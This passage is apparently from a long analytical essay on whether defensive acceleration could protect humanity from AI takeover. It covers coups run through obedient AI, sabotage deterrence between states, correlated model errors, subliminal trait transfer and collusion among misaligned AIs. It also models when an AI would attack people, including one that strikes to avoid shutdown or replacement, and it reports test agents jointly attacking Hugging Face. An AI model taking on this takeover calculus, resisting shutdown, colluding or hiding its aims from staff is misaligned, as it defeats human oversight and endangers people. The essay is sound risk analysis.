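A small group could gain a state's power from within. Davidson mentions a coup in which obedient AIs run the government and much of the economy for the plotters, giving them unprecedented control. The plotters could then make the economic route easier by blocking the trade that would otherwise spread the country's technology abroad.

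Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them and engineers to keep the power on, and a coup can fail if enough of these people refuse. AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs and obeying the plotters. The plotters would need an advantage only over their opponents at home, not over every other country, and success would give them the state's army and nuclear weapons. A misaligned AI could seize power for itself in the same way, or help human plotters who wrongly believed it was loyal to them.

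Foreign nuclear weapons offer little protection against a domestic takeover, since governments do not usually risk nuclear war over a change of power in another country. The safeguards would therefore have to be domestic. A government could keep humans in positions where their refusal matters, buy military AI from several suppliers, and let independent inspectors check that the systems reject unlawful orders. It would have to do this before it hands the work to AI. Decentralized physical defences might also help, because local authorities with their own security forces would be harder to replace all at once.

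### Sabotage by rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that other powerful states would try to disable a leader's AI project before it succeeded, and that knowing this could deter the leader from making the attempt. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They present it as a situation that may soon exist between major powers and deny that they are recommending attacks.

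The means range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are realistic because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous, hot buildings that are hard to hide underground. Security at most laboratories is also lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to agree on a ladder of escalation, discuss which projects they consider intolerable, and let others verify what their data centres are doing. The original paper also proposes siting data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

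The main objection is that governments might not know when to strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would lead China to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could set the threshold at AI systems doing research on their successors with no human involvement. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

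A line drawn at fully automated research is much clearer than one drawn at "human-level AI", but people outside the company still have to detect when it is crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to monitor than new algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. A software-only intelligence explosion would be even harder to detect, because it could happen in data centres that rivals had been watching for years. Governments that know they could miss the signs may be tempted to strike early in case a rival does.

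Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between automated research and superintelligence. Nine months might be enough for a spy to notice and for a government to act on the report. But the government would have to believe the report and judge the project dangerous enough to justify attacking another great power. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Sabotage also invites retaliation. If the United States extended its threat of a nuclear response to cover a cyberattack on an AI project, China might prefer to risk American superintelligence.

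Sabotage would probably only delay AI development. Companies can rebuild data centres and restore backups, and Mowshowitz is not confident that even a well-resourced effort would cause a delay of months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but calls a permanent halt implausible. A delay could still be valuable for d/acc if people used it to install defences.

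However, the two programmes conflict over security. MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Buterin wants chips and software that nobody can hack. If he succeeded and AI companies used the same technology, rival states would lose their mildest forms of sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

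Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have instead proposed making a lead less valuable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an AI race to the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they propose deterring conflict through greater resilience. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Another RAND paper, published in July 2026, argues that countries or companies that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they withstand its disruptions better. This approach is close to d/acc in spirit and does not require anyone to detect a secret project, but it works only if the lead is small enough for the losers to survive while they are behind.

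### How concentrated the frontier is

In August 2025 AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen laboratories in the United States, and several more in allied European countries, that were trying to build frontier models. That is enough to meet the requirement for multiple actors, but AI Futures saw only a few companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

The gap between countries was also fairly small. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. Leading Chinese companies were increasingly releasing open models, which let people elsewhere run a capable system without an American developer's permission.

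Frontier developers do less well on independence. Few organizations can afford the hardware to train a leading model, and those few rely on a chip supply chain spread over several countries. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy. Most organizations that can run an open-weight model can't train its successor, so they depend on a handful of developers continuing to publish weights.

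Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a developer's consent can matter. In April 2026, only about fifty organizations had access to the model. A hospital or power company outside that group could not use it to look for flaws in its own software, however much it was willing to pay. Anthropic had good reason to restrict access, because the same model would have helped criminals.

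### What public models leave out

A ranking of public models covers only what companies have chosen to release, so one made in April 2026 would have left out Mythos Preview. Companies can also use their own models more intensively than any customer can, so two laboratories whose products score the same may differ greatly in how many copies of their models they run on AI research.

Publicly known models may also be close in capability partly because developers publish their work. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, included a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power on a problem. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to build R1. Rivals that keep up this way depend on the leader continuing to release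 and describe its models.

During a takeoff, the leader might stop serving customers, because its chips could be worth more to it running AI researchers and secrecy would protect it from imitators and saboteurs. Leaks could also stop. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs replace a laboratory's human staff, no employee is left to sell its secrets or take them to a competitor. Rivals with less advanced AI would also find cyberattacks harder. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

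Davidson's example of the German factories suggests instead that a leader has to share knowledge with the people who own the machines if it wants to build things in the physical world. But that need may arise only after a software explosion has ended. Until then the leader can work alone, and a lead of a few months can become a large lead in capability. A follower that had relied on the leader's publications would have to make every advance itself when advances were coming fastest.

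## Whether rival AIs would be independent of each other

If several developers stay close in capability throughout a takeoff, power is balanced among the AIs' owners, but that protects people from misaligned AI only if some capable system stays on the human side. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two rival countries' misaligned AIs make a deal with each other. People would escape that outcome if at least one leading AI were aligned and could hold off the rest, or if the misaligned AIs failed to cooperate.

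### One trustworthy system among five

Imagine that five laboratories reach superintelligence at about the same time, and that each has a 30% chance of producing an aligned system. If their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one aligned system is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

or 83%. If the outcomes are fully correlated, the laboratories all succeed or all fail, and the chance is 30%, the same as for a single laboratory.

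The outcomes are probably partly correlated. The middle column of the table assumes a 50% chance that they are independent and a 50% chance that something the laboratories share, such as their training method, determines the result for all of them.

| Number of laboratories | Independent | Half-and-half | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 65% | 30% |

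In the half-and-half case, adding laboratories could never raise the chance above 65%. This kind of correlation is why Demski doubts that hundreds of companies would be enough. He added that data contamination, where one AI's output ends up in another's training data, has already made some AIs act like others.

This problem would remain even if progress were slower. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if AI systems are similar, whether the first advanced one is aligned will largely predict whether later ones are. Much would then depend on the first system, even in a gradual takeoff. Extra years would help people install air filters, but they would make the leading AIs more varied only if developers used the time to try different approaches.

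Correlation also raises the chance that all five systems are aligned, from 0.2% if the outcomes are independent to 30% if they are fully correlated. Someone who thinks that a single misaligned superintelligence is enough to destroy humanity should therefore prefer correlated outcomes. Buterin's plan benefits from independence because it assumes that good systems can hold off bad ones. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Davidson argued that Buterin's view should make people much happier about a world in which only one laboratory solves alignment. He also took it as a reason not to merge the laboratories into a single project.

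Racing might reduce each laboratory's chance of success below 30%. If making a system trustworthy takes as long as Kokotajlo expects, a laboratory that did the extra work would fall too far behind to protect anyone, and one that kept up would probably have skipped that work. If racing cut each laboratory's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one aligned system would fall to 41%, even if the outcomes were independent.

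Kokotajlo did not explain why he expected a delay of more than three months. The delay could shrink if someone found a cheap alignment method and published it. All five laboratories might then adopt that method. Each would have a better chance of success, but they would all fail if the method had a hidden flaw.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Nobody can yet measure whether superintelligences from different companies would share goals, but researchers have measured whether existing models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models,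 where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Separate ownership made little difference to how often models made the same errors. When two models in the 71-model comparison both got a question wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised the rate of agreement by about five points. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

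Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

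Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, so a score of zero means that the models agree no more often than they would by chance. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its band from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and using a different architecture (the model's basic design) did not seem enough to avoid it.

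These results come from multiple-choice tests and, in one of Kim and colleagues' three comparisons, from rating job applicants. They show that models' errors are correlated, but not why. Some of the agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since two accurate models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong. More importantly, models that make the same mistakes may not have the same goals. Two models may get the same fact wrong because their developers used the same web pages, yet have different aims after later training. The studies do weaken the assumption that AIs from separate companies will have separate failings.

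They also suggest that people could have a reliable AI and fail to recognize it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote did worse because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. In the five-laboratory example, 83% is likewise the chance that an aligned system exists. People would still have to identify it while the other systems also claimed to be aligned. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented under Kokotajlo's post that whether humans can evaluate alignment in 2028 seems more important than whether they can build an aligned system of human-level ability.

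### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also acquire traits from one another through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They used a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for cats, to generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A "student" model trained on the numbers often acquired the same preference.

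Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. If teacher and student begin as copies of the same network, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its internal settings toward the teacher's, and its other behaviour can change too. Cloud and colleagues found that when the student was trained on numbers, the effect largely required the two to share a base model, the general-purpose model that developers start with before more specialized training.

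Later experiments showed that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers prompted a version of Qwen, a Chinese model, to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. When they trained another copy of the model on these numbers, it named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers. After the same training, a Llama model from Meta did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

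Tang and colleagues varied the models' starting settings, training data, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of these for the student to pick up the teacher's preference. They counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group, whose teachers had no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
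|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

The students were small models, and the traits were preferences for animals, which are very different from an ambition to take over the world. Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also usually disappeared when they tested the model with different opening instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did transfer a trait while retraining a whole model, but that model was very small by today's standards.

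Ordinary text may transfer traits between different companies' models better than lists of numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through written text, even after researchers had filtered it. Text can carry more meaning than a list of numbers, and it makes up much of companies' training data.

The danger for d/acc is greatest when a company builds on another's model or trains its own on a rival's output. Followers do this to stay close to the frontier, which helps keep the world multipolar. But if the leader's AI is misaligned, copying it could spread the misalignment to the systems meant to check it. Five companies that each trained a base model from scratch would be less exposed, but each would need more time and chips to keep up.

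### Would misaligned AIs work together?

Even AIs with very different goals could cooperate against humans, because each could benefit from removing human control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). All of these agents were OpenAI's, so the attack is little evidence of whether rival developers' AIs would cooperate. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies.

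Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that if several superintelligences were misaligned and none were aligned, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". He considered whether a government could protect itself by supplying different military units with AIs from different companies. That might stop one AI from controlling the whole army, but systems with entirely separate histories could still all end up misaligned and collude.

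Another commenter replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs take over and share everything equally, each gets a third. Humans could offer one of them 80% of all future resources for help against the other two. Suppose that AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount and is certain that the takeover would succeed. It should accept the offer if it sees more than about a 42% chance that it would both win alongside the humans and receive the promised share, because 0.8 × 0.42 is about one third. If it gives the takeover only a 60% chance of success, the threshold falls to 25%.

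Davidson made a broader case for expecting some AIs to defect. A single faction that sided with humans could inform on all the others, and humans could openly invite factions to do so. He also thought humans could make more believable promises than the AIs could, because humans can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs that planned to break the law and deceive people to seize power would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have undermined the rule of law.

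An AI might not need a large reward to inform on other AIs. Some AIs would gain less and less from each additional share of resources, as most people do from each additional million dollars. If an AI could satisfy nearly all its wishes with 1% of the world's resources, it would prefer a reliable offer of 1% to a takeover attempt with a 10% risk of failure.

Finnveden supported offering deals to AIs but did not think the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would need a large share to be satisfied, and he doubted that humans would credibly offer that much. Even if generous offers would work, he put the chance that humans would make them below 50%. He also expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they would have less need to trust one another's promises.

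Davidson answered that a few people could make an offer without persuading everyone else. Finnveden thought this would be hard without a government, since later governments could cancel any rights the group granted. AI systems cannot currently own property or sue, so a government would probably have to change the law before its institutions could guarantee payment. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not.

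Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that humans cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither verify nor enforce it, and the AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. If they asked the AI for tools to bind it to the agreement, he argued, it would design ones that did not work. Even if it gave them a mathematical proof of its good behaviour, it might be exploiting an error in the software that checked the proof or in how people understood the result.

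This objection is strongest when humans need the AI to fight for them. If it defeats the other superintelligences, it has no equal left, and nobody can make it keep its side of the bargain. But humans need to trust an AI much less if it only informs on others, because they can examine its evidence before rewarding it. Davidson thought people would easily understand some kinds of evidence, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers, or an experiment showing that it knew an answer and withheld it.

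Finnveden expected that once AIs passed some level of capability, humans could no longer judge such accusations. The evidence might depend on information they could not obtain, or the argument might be too complicated for them to find its flaw. Davidson accepted that a misaligned AI might choose a plan too complicated for an informer to explain, although this would leave it fewer plans to choose from. Informing is therefore most likely to work early, while people can still follow the evidence and shut down the plotters.

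### Designing systems that cannot easily collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that developers could make collusion among AI systems much harder by organizing them differently. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objected to treating advanced AI as a mind with goals of its own. He later adapted part of that report in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which describes how people could use superhuman AI for large projects without giving any one system control of the whole. Several AIs compete to propose plans, and humans choose a plan with help from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialized systems then carry out small parts of the plan, while separate systems monitor the work and report to humans.

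He listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it can succeed even if some systems refuse | a single defector can ruin it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | the systems have different histories and opposing goals |
| any two systems can communicate freely | information can pass only through a few channels |
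| the systems make repeated decisions that others can observe | each system makes one decision that others can barely observe |
| all the systems know these circumstances | the systems lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler argued that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to create the conditions in the right-hand column. Competing proposals and independent critics give better answers, and systems with narrow tasks need to know less about the wider world. He concluded that people could use superintelligent systems, including for work on AI safety, without trusting any individual system.

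The strength of this protection depends on how different the critics are. Suppose that 20 AIs review a dangerous plan and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 88% if they act independently, but only 10% if they all respond identically. Kim and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they used models to mark other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A company could give its critics different instructions and reward them for finding each other's errors, but critics built on a single base model might still miss the same errors.

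The leading AIs in a race would meet few of the conditions in Drexler's right-hand column. There would be few of them, developers would probably train them in similar ways, and companies would want them to act on their own for long periods with internet access. AIs that could predict one another well might even coordinate without exchanging messages. Drexler thinks the systems a careful developer could build would be useful enough to spread widely, but someone else could still connect powerful models into a single agent with broad goals. He accepts that some people will build dangerous AI through incompetence or malice, and says stable safety therefore needs stable defence.

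### Defences that the leading AI might neglect

Davidson's comparison of the AI's project list with one by human experts is meant to reveal whether the AI is neglecting the defences that would stop it. He thought such neglect would be risky for the AI, because if staff noticed and trained it to stop holding back, they might also remove its misalignment.

Kokotajlo responded with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people do not want the company to gain unaccountable power, and outside experts could list the ten best reforms to how it is run. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was pursuing none of them. Yet there is no public outcry, because people cannot easily tell a company with different priorities from one with bad intentions. He expected an AI company's staff to have the same trouble with their AI.

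Finnveden replied that success would depend on how much pressure the critics could apply. A few charities would have little influence on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society acting together would have a great deal, and he thought a company's employees had comparable power over their own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at the company supported d/acc and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining that the leaders trusted it and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, and that only a few junior employees were suspicious of it.

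Comparing lists would also be better at finding missing projects than defective ones. One commenter imagined an AI supplying filters that stopped every virus except the one it meant to release. Air filters would appear on both lists, so the comparison would miss the defect, and staff would have to test the filters against threats that the AI had not chosen. They could ask another company's AI to design the tests, but a system trained in a similar way might miss the same gap. Political leaders might also refuse a foreign company's help. Kokotajlo expected American leaders to reject an analyzer designed by DeepCent, the Chinese company in *AI 2027*, and thought they would be right to, since DeepCent's AI was misaligned as well.

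## What defence still achieves when an assumption fails

Buterin's argument assumes that there is time to build defences, that defenders stay near the frontier, and that AIs stay on the defenders' side. Defences may still do some good if one of these assumptions fails. The table divides the possibilities by takeoff speed and number of leading actors. "Slow" means a takeoff of several years, and "fast" means one of less than a year. "Many actors" means that several actors have AI of similar capability throughout the takeoff.

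| Case | Who builds the defences | With which AI | In what time | What would most likely defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, many actors | Governments, companies and local authorities | Their own models, close to the frontier | Years | Nobody pays for them, or the AIs share a flaw |
| Slow, one leader | The leader, and anyone it allows to help | The leader's model, or open models well behind it | Years | The leader withholds access, or its AI does the work badly on purpose |
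| Fast, many actors | A few AI companies and their governments | Powerful models that nobody has had time to check | Months | Construction takes too long, or the AIs turn on people |
| Fast, one leader | Whoever started before the takeoff | Older models and simple tools | Only the time before the takeoff | An attack that nobody foresaw |

A slow takeoff with a single leader leaves enough time to install filters and replace chips, but the work depends on the leader's goodwill. If the leader's AI is secretly misaligned, people at least have years to test what it designs. In a fast takeoff with many actors, defenders have capable AI but almost no time, so they could patch software but not refit buildings. They would also get fewer warnings. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that people learned to handle cars and guns from weaker versions that did manageable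 harm, and that even a temporary burst of AI progress could remove this chance to learn.

Defenders may have a chance even in a fast takeoff with one leader. In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued, like Christiano, that slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world before the first superintelligence arrived, partly by improving security. He also listed protections that do not rely on another ambitious AI, such as systems that only check code for hidden flaws and tools whose workings humans can verify. He suggested that in some areas defence may be so much easier than attack that a weaker mind can hold off a stronger one. An air filter installed in 2026 would be a modest example of such a defence.

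### Deterring an AI that expects to win

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defences could deter an AI from attacking even if they wouldn't fully stop the attack. He concedes that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, but thinks a high probability of an attack "even partially failing" would strongly discourage an AI that already held a powerful position.

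A standard model of war shows how this could work. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies it to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. Two sides divide a pot of resources, and a war destroys part of the pot and gives the winner the rest. One side gains by attacking if

p(1 − d) > q

where p is its chance of winning, d is the share that war destroys, and q is the share it already has. Suppose that an AI has 70% of everything it wants and that a war would destroy 10% of the pot. With a 90% chance of winning, it expects 81% from an attack, so it attacks. If defences reduce its chance to 75%, it expects only 67.5% and does better to keep the peace. Those defences would fail three times out of four, yet they would prevent the war.

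This works only if the AI has something to lose. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that a misaligned AI would value its best peaceful option at close to zero, because it would want almost nothing that people want. If q is 5% instead of 70%, attacking is worthwhile for the AI whenever its chance of winning is above about 6%. An AI can run half the economy and still have little to lose if it has to run it for someone else's purposes.

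Deterrence also requires that the AI lose what it has if its attack fails. In Goldstein's model the loser gets nothing, but an AI with copies in many countries might keep a good deal. If the AI with a 70% share could keep a 50% share after a failed attack, the chance of winning it needs to make attacking worthwhile would fall from 78% to 50%. Defences that left it with a 75% chance would then no longer deter it.

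Deterrence also depends on the AI doubting that it would succeed. Carlsmith points out that an AI would have no such doubt if it could easily take over by many different routes. It could also choose a route that avoids anything it dislikes doing, so even a weak preference for being in control would be enough to make it attack. Goldstein also excludes AIs vastly stronger than humans, comparing them to people stepping on anthills.

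Where the model applies, whether the AI attacks depends on its own estimate of its chances, and Goldstein gives several reasons why this might differ from the human estimate. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyse evidence in very different ways. An overconfident AI could attack defences that would hold. Defenders could try to correct its estimate by showing it what they have built, but this would also help it look for gaps.

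Finally, the AI must not be better off waiting. If its chance of winning would rise from 75% this year to 95% in two years, and nobody is likely to interfere with it meanwhile, the defences only delay the attack. The delay is still useful if people use it to find out that the AI is misaligned. Otherwise, they have to keep improving the defences as fast as the AI improves.

An AI that expects people to replace it has the opposite problem. Ord, quoted in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, says that a model facing replacement within months may have to act "as soon as it has any chance of beating us". Saklakov's formal model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) can quantify this incentive. If an AI earns one unit of reward per period, values reward in each period at 99% of reward in the one before, and faces a 1% chance of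 shutdown per period, peace is worth about 50 units to it. A takeover is worth 99 units, minus whatever it loses by fighting.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so only heavy losses from fighting could deter the AI. Suppose instead that an attack can fail, and that the AI is shut down if it does but loses nothing else by fighting. The AI then attacks if its chance of winning is above 51%. That threshold falls to 9% if the AI faces a 10% chance of shutdown per period while it waits, and rises to 92% if that chance is 0.1%.

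People who want to deter an AI therefore have a reason to make its position secure, while people who fear it have a reason to make it less secure. Goldstein notes that countries often start wars because a rival is growing stronger, and that the rival may see this coming and strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same danger between humans and AI, even when both would prefer to cooperate. Buterin's fallback is most plausible for an AI that is comfortable, patient and only moderately stronger than its opponents. Such an AI is more likely in a slow takeoff than a fast one.

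### Surviving the first strike

Kokotajlo agreed that if deterrence failed, the defences might still stop an AI from destroying its opponents in one sudden blow. He also suspected that real events would be messier than *AI 2027*, which aimed to be simple and short. But he expected the AI to win the war that followed. In his example, a secure power grid would not help France against an army of robots.

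Surviving helps only if the survivors' position improves afterwards. If the attacker starts with four times the survivors' industrial capacity and doubles its own every year while theirs stays the same, it will have sixteen times as much after two years. The survivors' position would improve over time if the attacker still needed human workers, or if another country with a comparable AI joined them. Both are more likely in a slow takeoff with many actors, which was already the best case for the defenders.

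This also affects what Buterin can count as a partial failure. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post argued that an AI need not worry about people who survive a plague in bunkers, because they could never build an economy to match its own and would reveal themselves if they tried. If so, an attack that killed 95% of humanity would achieve everything the AI needed, and it could be deterred only if some of the survivors were able to hit back.

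Buterin's first precondition, that local authorities run physical security, partly answers this. Lukas Finnveden took it to mean that no single AI might control all the armed forces, even within the United States. He doubted, though, that the AIs of local police forces could stand up to those of the national military. Kokotajlo agreed that the American government could arm itself in a way that would survive the misalignment of every OpenBrain system. He did not expect it to do so in the scenario, because doing so would slow it down relative to China, officials have already decided that the AIs are trustworthy, and the AIs are better at politics than anyone who might object. A government with several more years might be less hurried, but the other two reasons would remain if the AI hid its aims well.

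They disagree more deeply about what defence should consist of. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", since a powerful AI could take over any central authority set up to do the hunting. Kokotajlo shares this preference but thinks people do not always have the choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot feasibly give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He concluded that, with superintelligence, the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, while less powerful misaligned ones may be tolerable. Even on this view, widespread defences would be useful against the weaker systems, and the most powerful, aligned AIs would have less need to hunt them down.

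### A slow takeoff that still ends badly

Slow progress with many actors might only delay the danger. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts from assumptions close to Buterin's hopes. In its scenario, superintelligence is somewhat kind, experiments on weaker AIs show roughly how stronger ones will behave, and defensive systems detect and stop any AI that tries to race ahead, but nobody fully solves alignment and no single authority takes charge. The author guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 years very optimistic.

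The argument resembles ones that Hanson has made. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so some lineages will care more than others about acquiring resources. Those lineages will grow faster and pass this tendency on to their descendants. If one of them starts with a thousandth of all resources and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else doubles theirs every two years, it will own half of everything in about twenty years.

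At first nobody has to lose anything, because everyone else also becomes about a thousand times richer in those twenty years. The danger comes when the solar system runs out of unclaimed resources. Humans then occupy land and sunlight that much faster and more capable beings could use, and even fairly decent societies have behaved badly when they had that kind of advantage. One of the essay's examples is the American settlers who kept moving Native Americans onto worse land. Air filters and secure software would not help much, since the AIs might never need to release a virus or break into anything.

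The AIs that still cared about humans could agree to stop this, and in the example they would start with 999 times the resources of the lineage they had to restrain. But they would have to act early. If AIs think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a one-year delay would give other lineages hundreds or thousands of subjective years in which to lose interest in human values. Competition could also change the AIs that still cared about humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

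One commenter objected that if someone could defend a region of space perfectly, humans would lose the rest of the universe but keep Earth. The commenter did not see how such a defence could exist, but d/acc would need it. Another compared the problem to seeing an early steam engine in 1712 and trying to plan for nuclear weapons and the internet. This commenter thought that any detailed plan would have failed, and that any drastic effect it had would probably have made things much worse. The author agreed that nobody can plan that far ahead in detail, but thought that people can still rule some paths out.

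A third commenter thought the argument was too optimistic because, even without evolution among machines, people with obedient AIs could treat everyone else as colonial powers treated their subjects.

The author admits to being very uncertain, and the conclusion depends on several steps, particularly that nobody restrains the fastest-growing lineage while it is still small. But the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff or a single leader. It is awkward for Buterin because the proposed remedy would hold more power than anyone should have under d/acc. That remedy is a permanent safeguard able to police every self-copying system while leaving harmless ones alone.

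### How much to spend

Someone deciding whether to fund defences does not know which of the four cases will occur. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Case | Probability | Cut in risk from defence | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, many actors | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Slow, one leader | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Fast, many actors | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
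| Fast, one leader | 20% | 5% | 1 point |

On average, defence cuts the initial risk by 29%, and 20 of those 29 points come from the case of a slow takeoff with many actors. This average assumes the initial risk is the same in every case, which is unlikely because the conditions that weaken defence also make a takeover easier.

Suppose instead that the initial risk of a takeover is 10% in a slow takeoff with many actors, 40% in a fast takeoff with one leader, and 20% in the other two cases. The total risk is then 20%. Defence lowers it by 4 percentage points, which is a 20% cut rather than a 29% cut.

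The result also changes if fast takeoff and a single leader tend to go together, as they would if faster-than-exponential progress widened small leads. In the original figures, one leader emerges in half of fast takeoffs and a third of slow ones. To strengthen the link, we can assume that every fast takeoff produces one leader, and either keep the figure for slow takeoffs at a third or assume that they all leave many actors.

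| | Average cut, equal initial risks | Total risk before defence, unequal initial risks | Points that defence removes | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 29% | 20% | 4.0 | 20% |
| Fast always means one leader, slow always means many | 32% | 22% | 3.8 | 17% |
| Fast always means one leader, slow unchanged | 26% | 24% | 3.6 | 15% |

With equal initial risks, the first change raises the average, because it turns every slow takeoff with one leader into the case where defence works best. With unequal risks, both changes lower the percentage cut, but the number of percentage points removed barely changes, because even a 5% cut in a 40% risk removes 2 points.

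A funder who becomes convinced that fast takeoff and a single leader go together has little reason to spend much less on defence. The funder has a stronger reason to spend more on other things, because the risk that remains after defence rises from 16% to as much as 20.4%. These figures describe a whole programme, so the next million dollars may achieve more or less than the average million. In a fast takeoff with one leader, nearly all the benefit would come from money spent beforehand.

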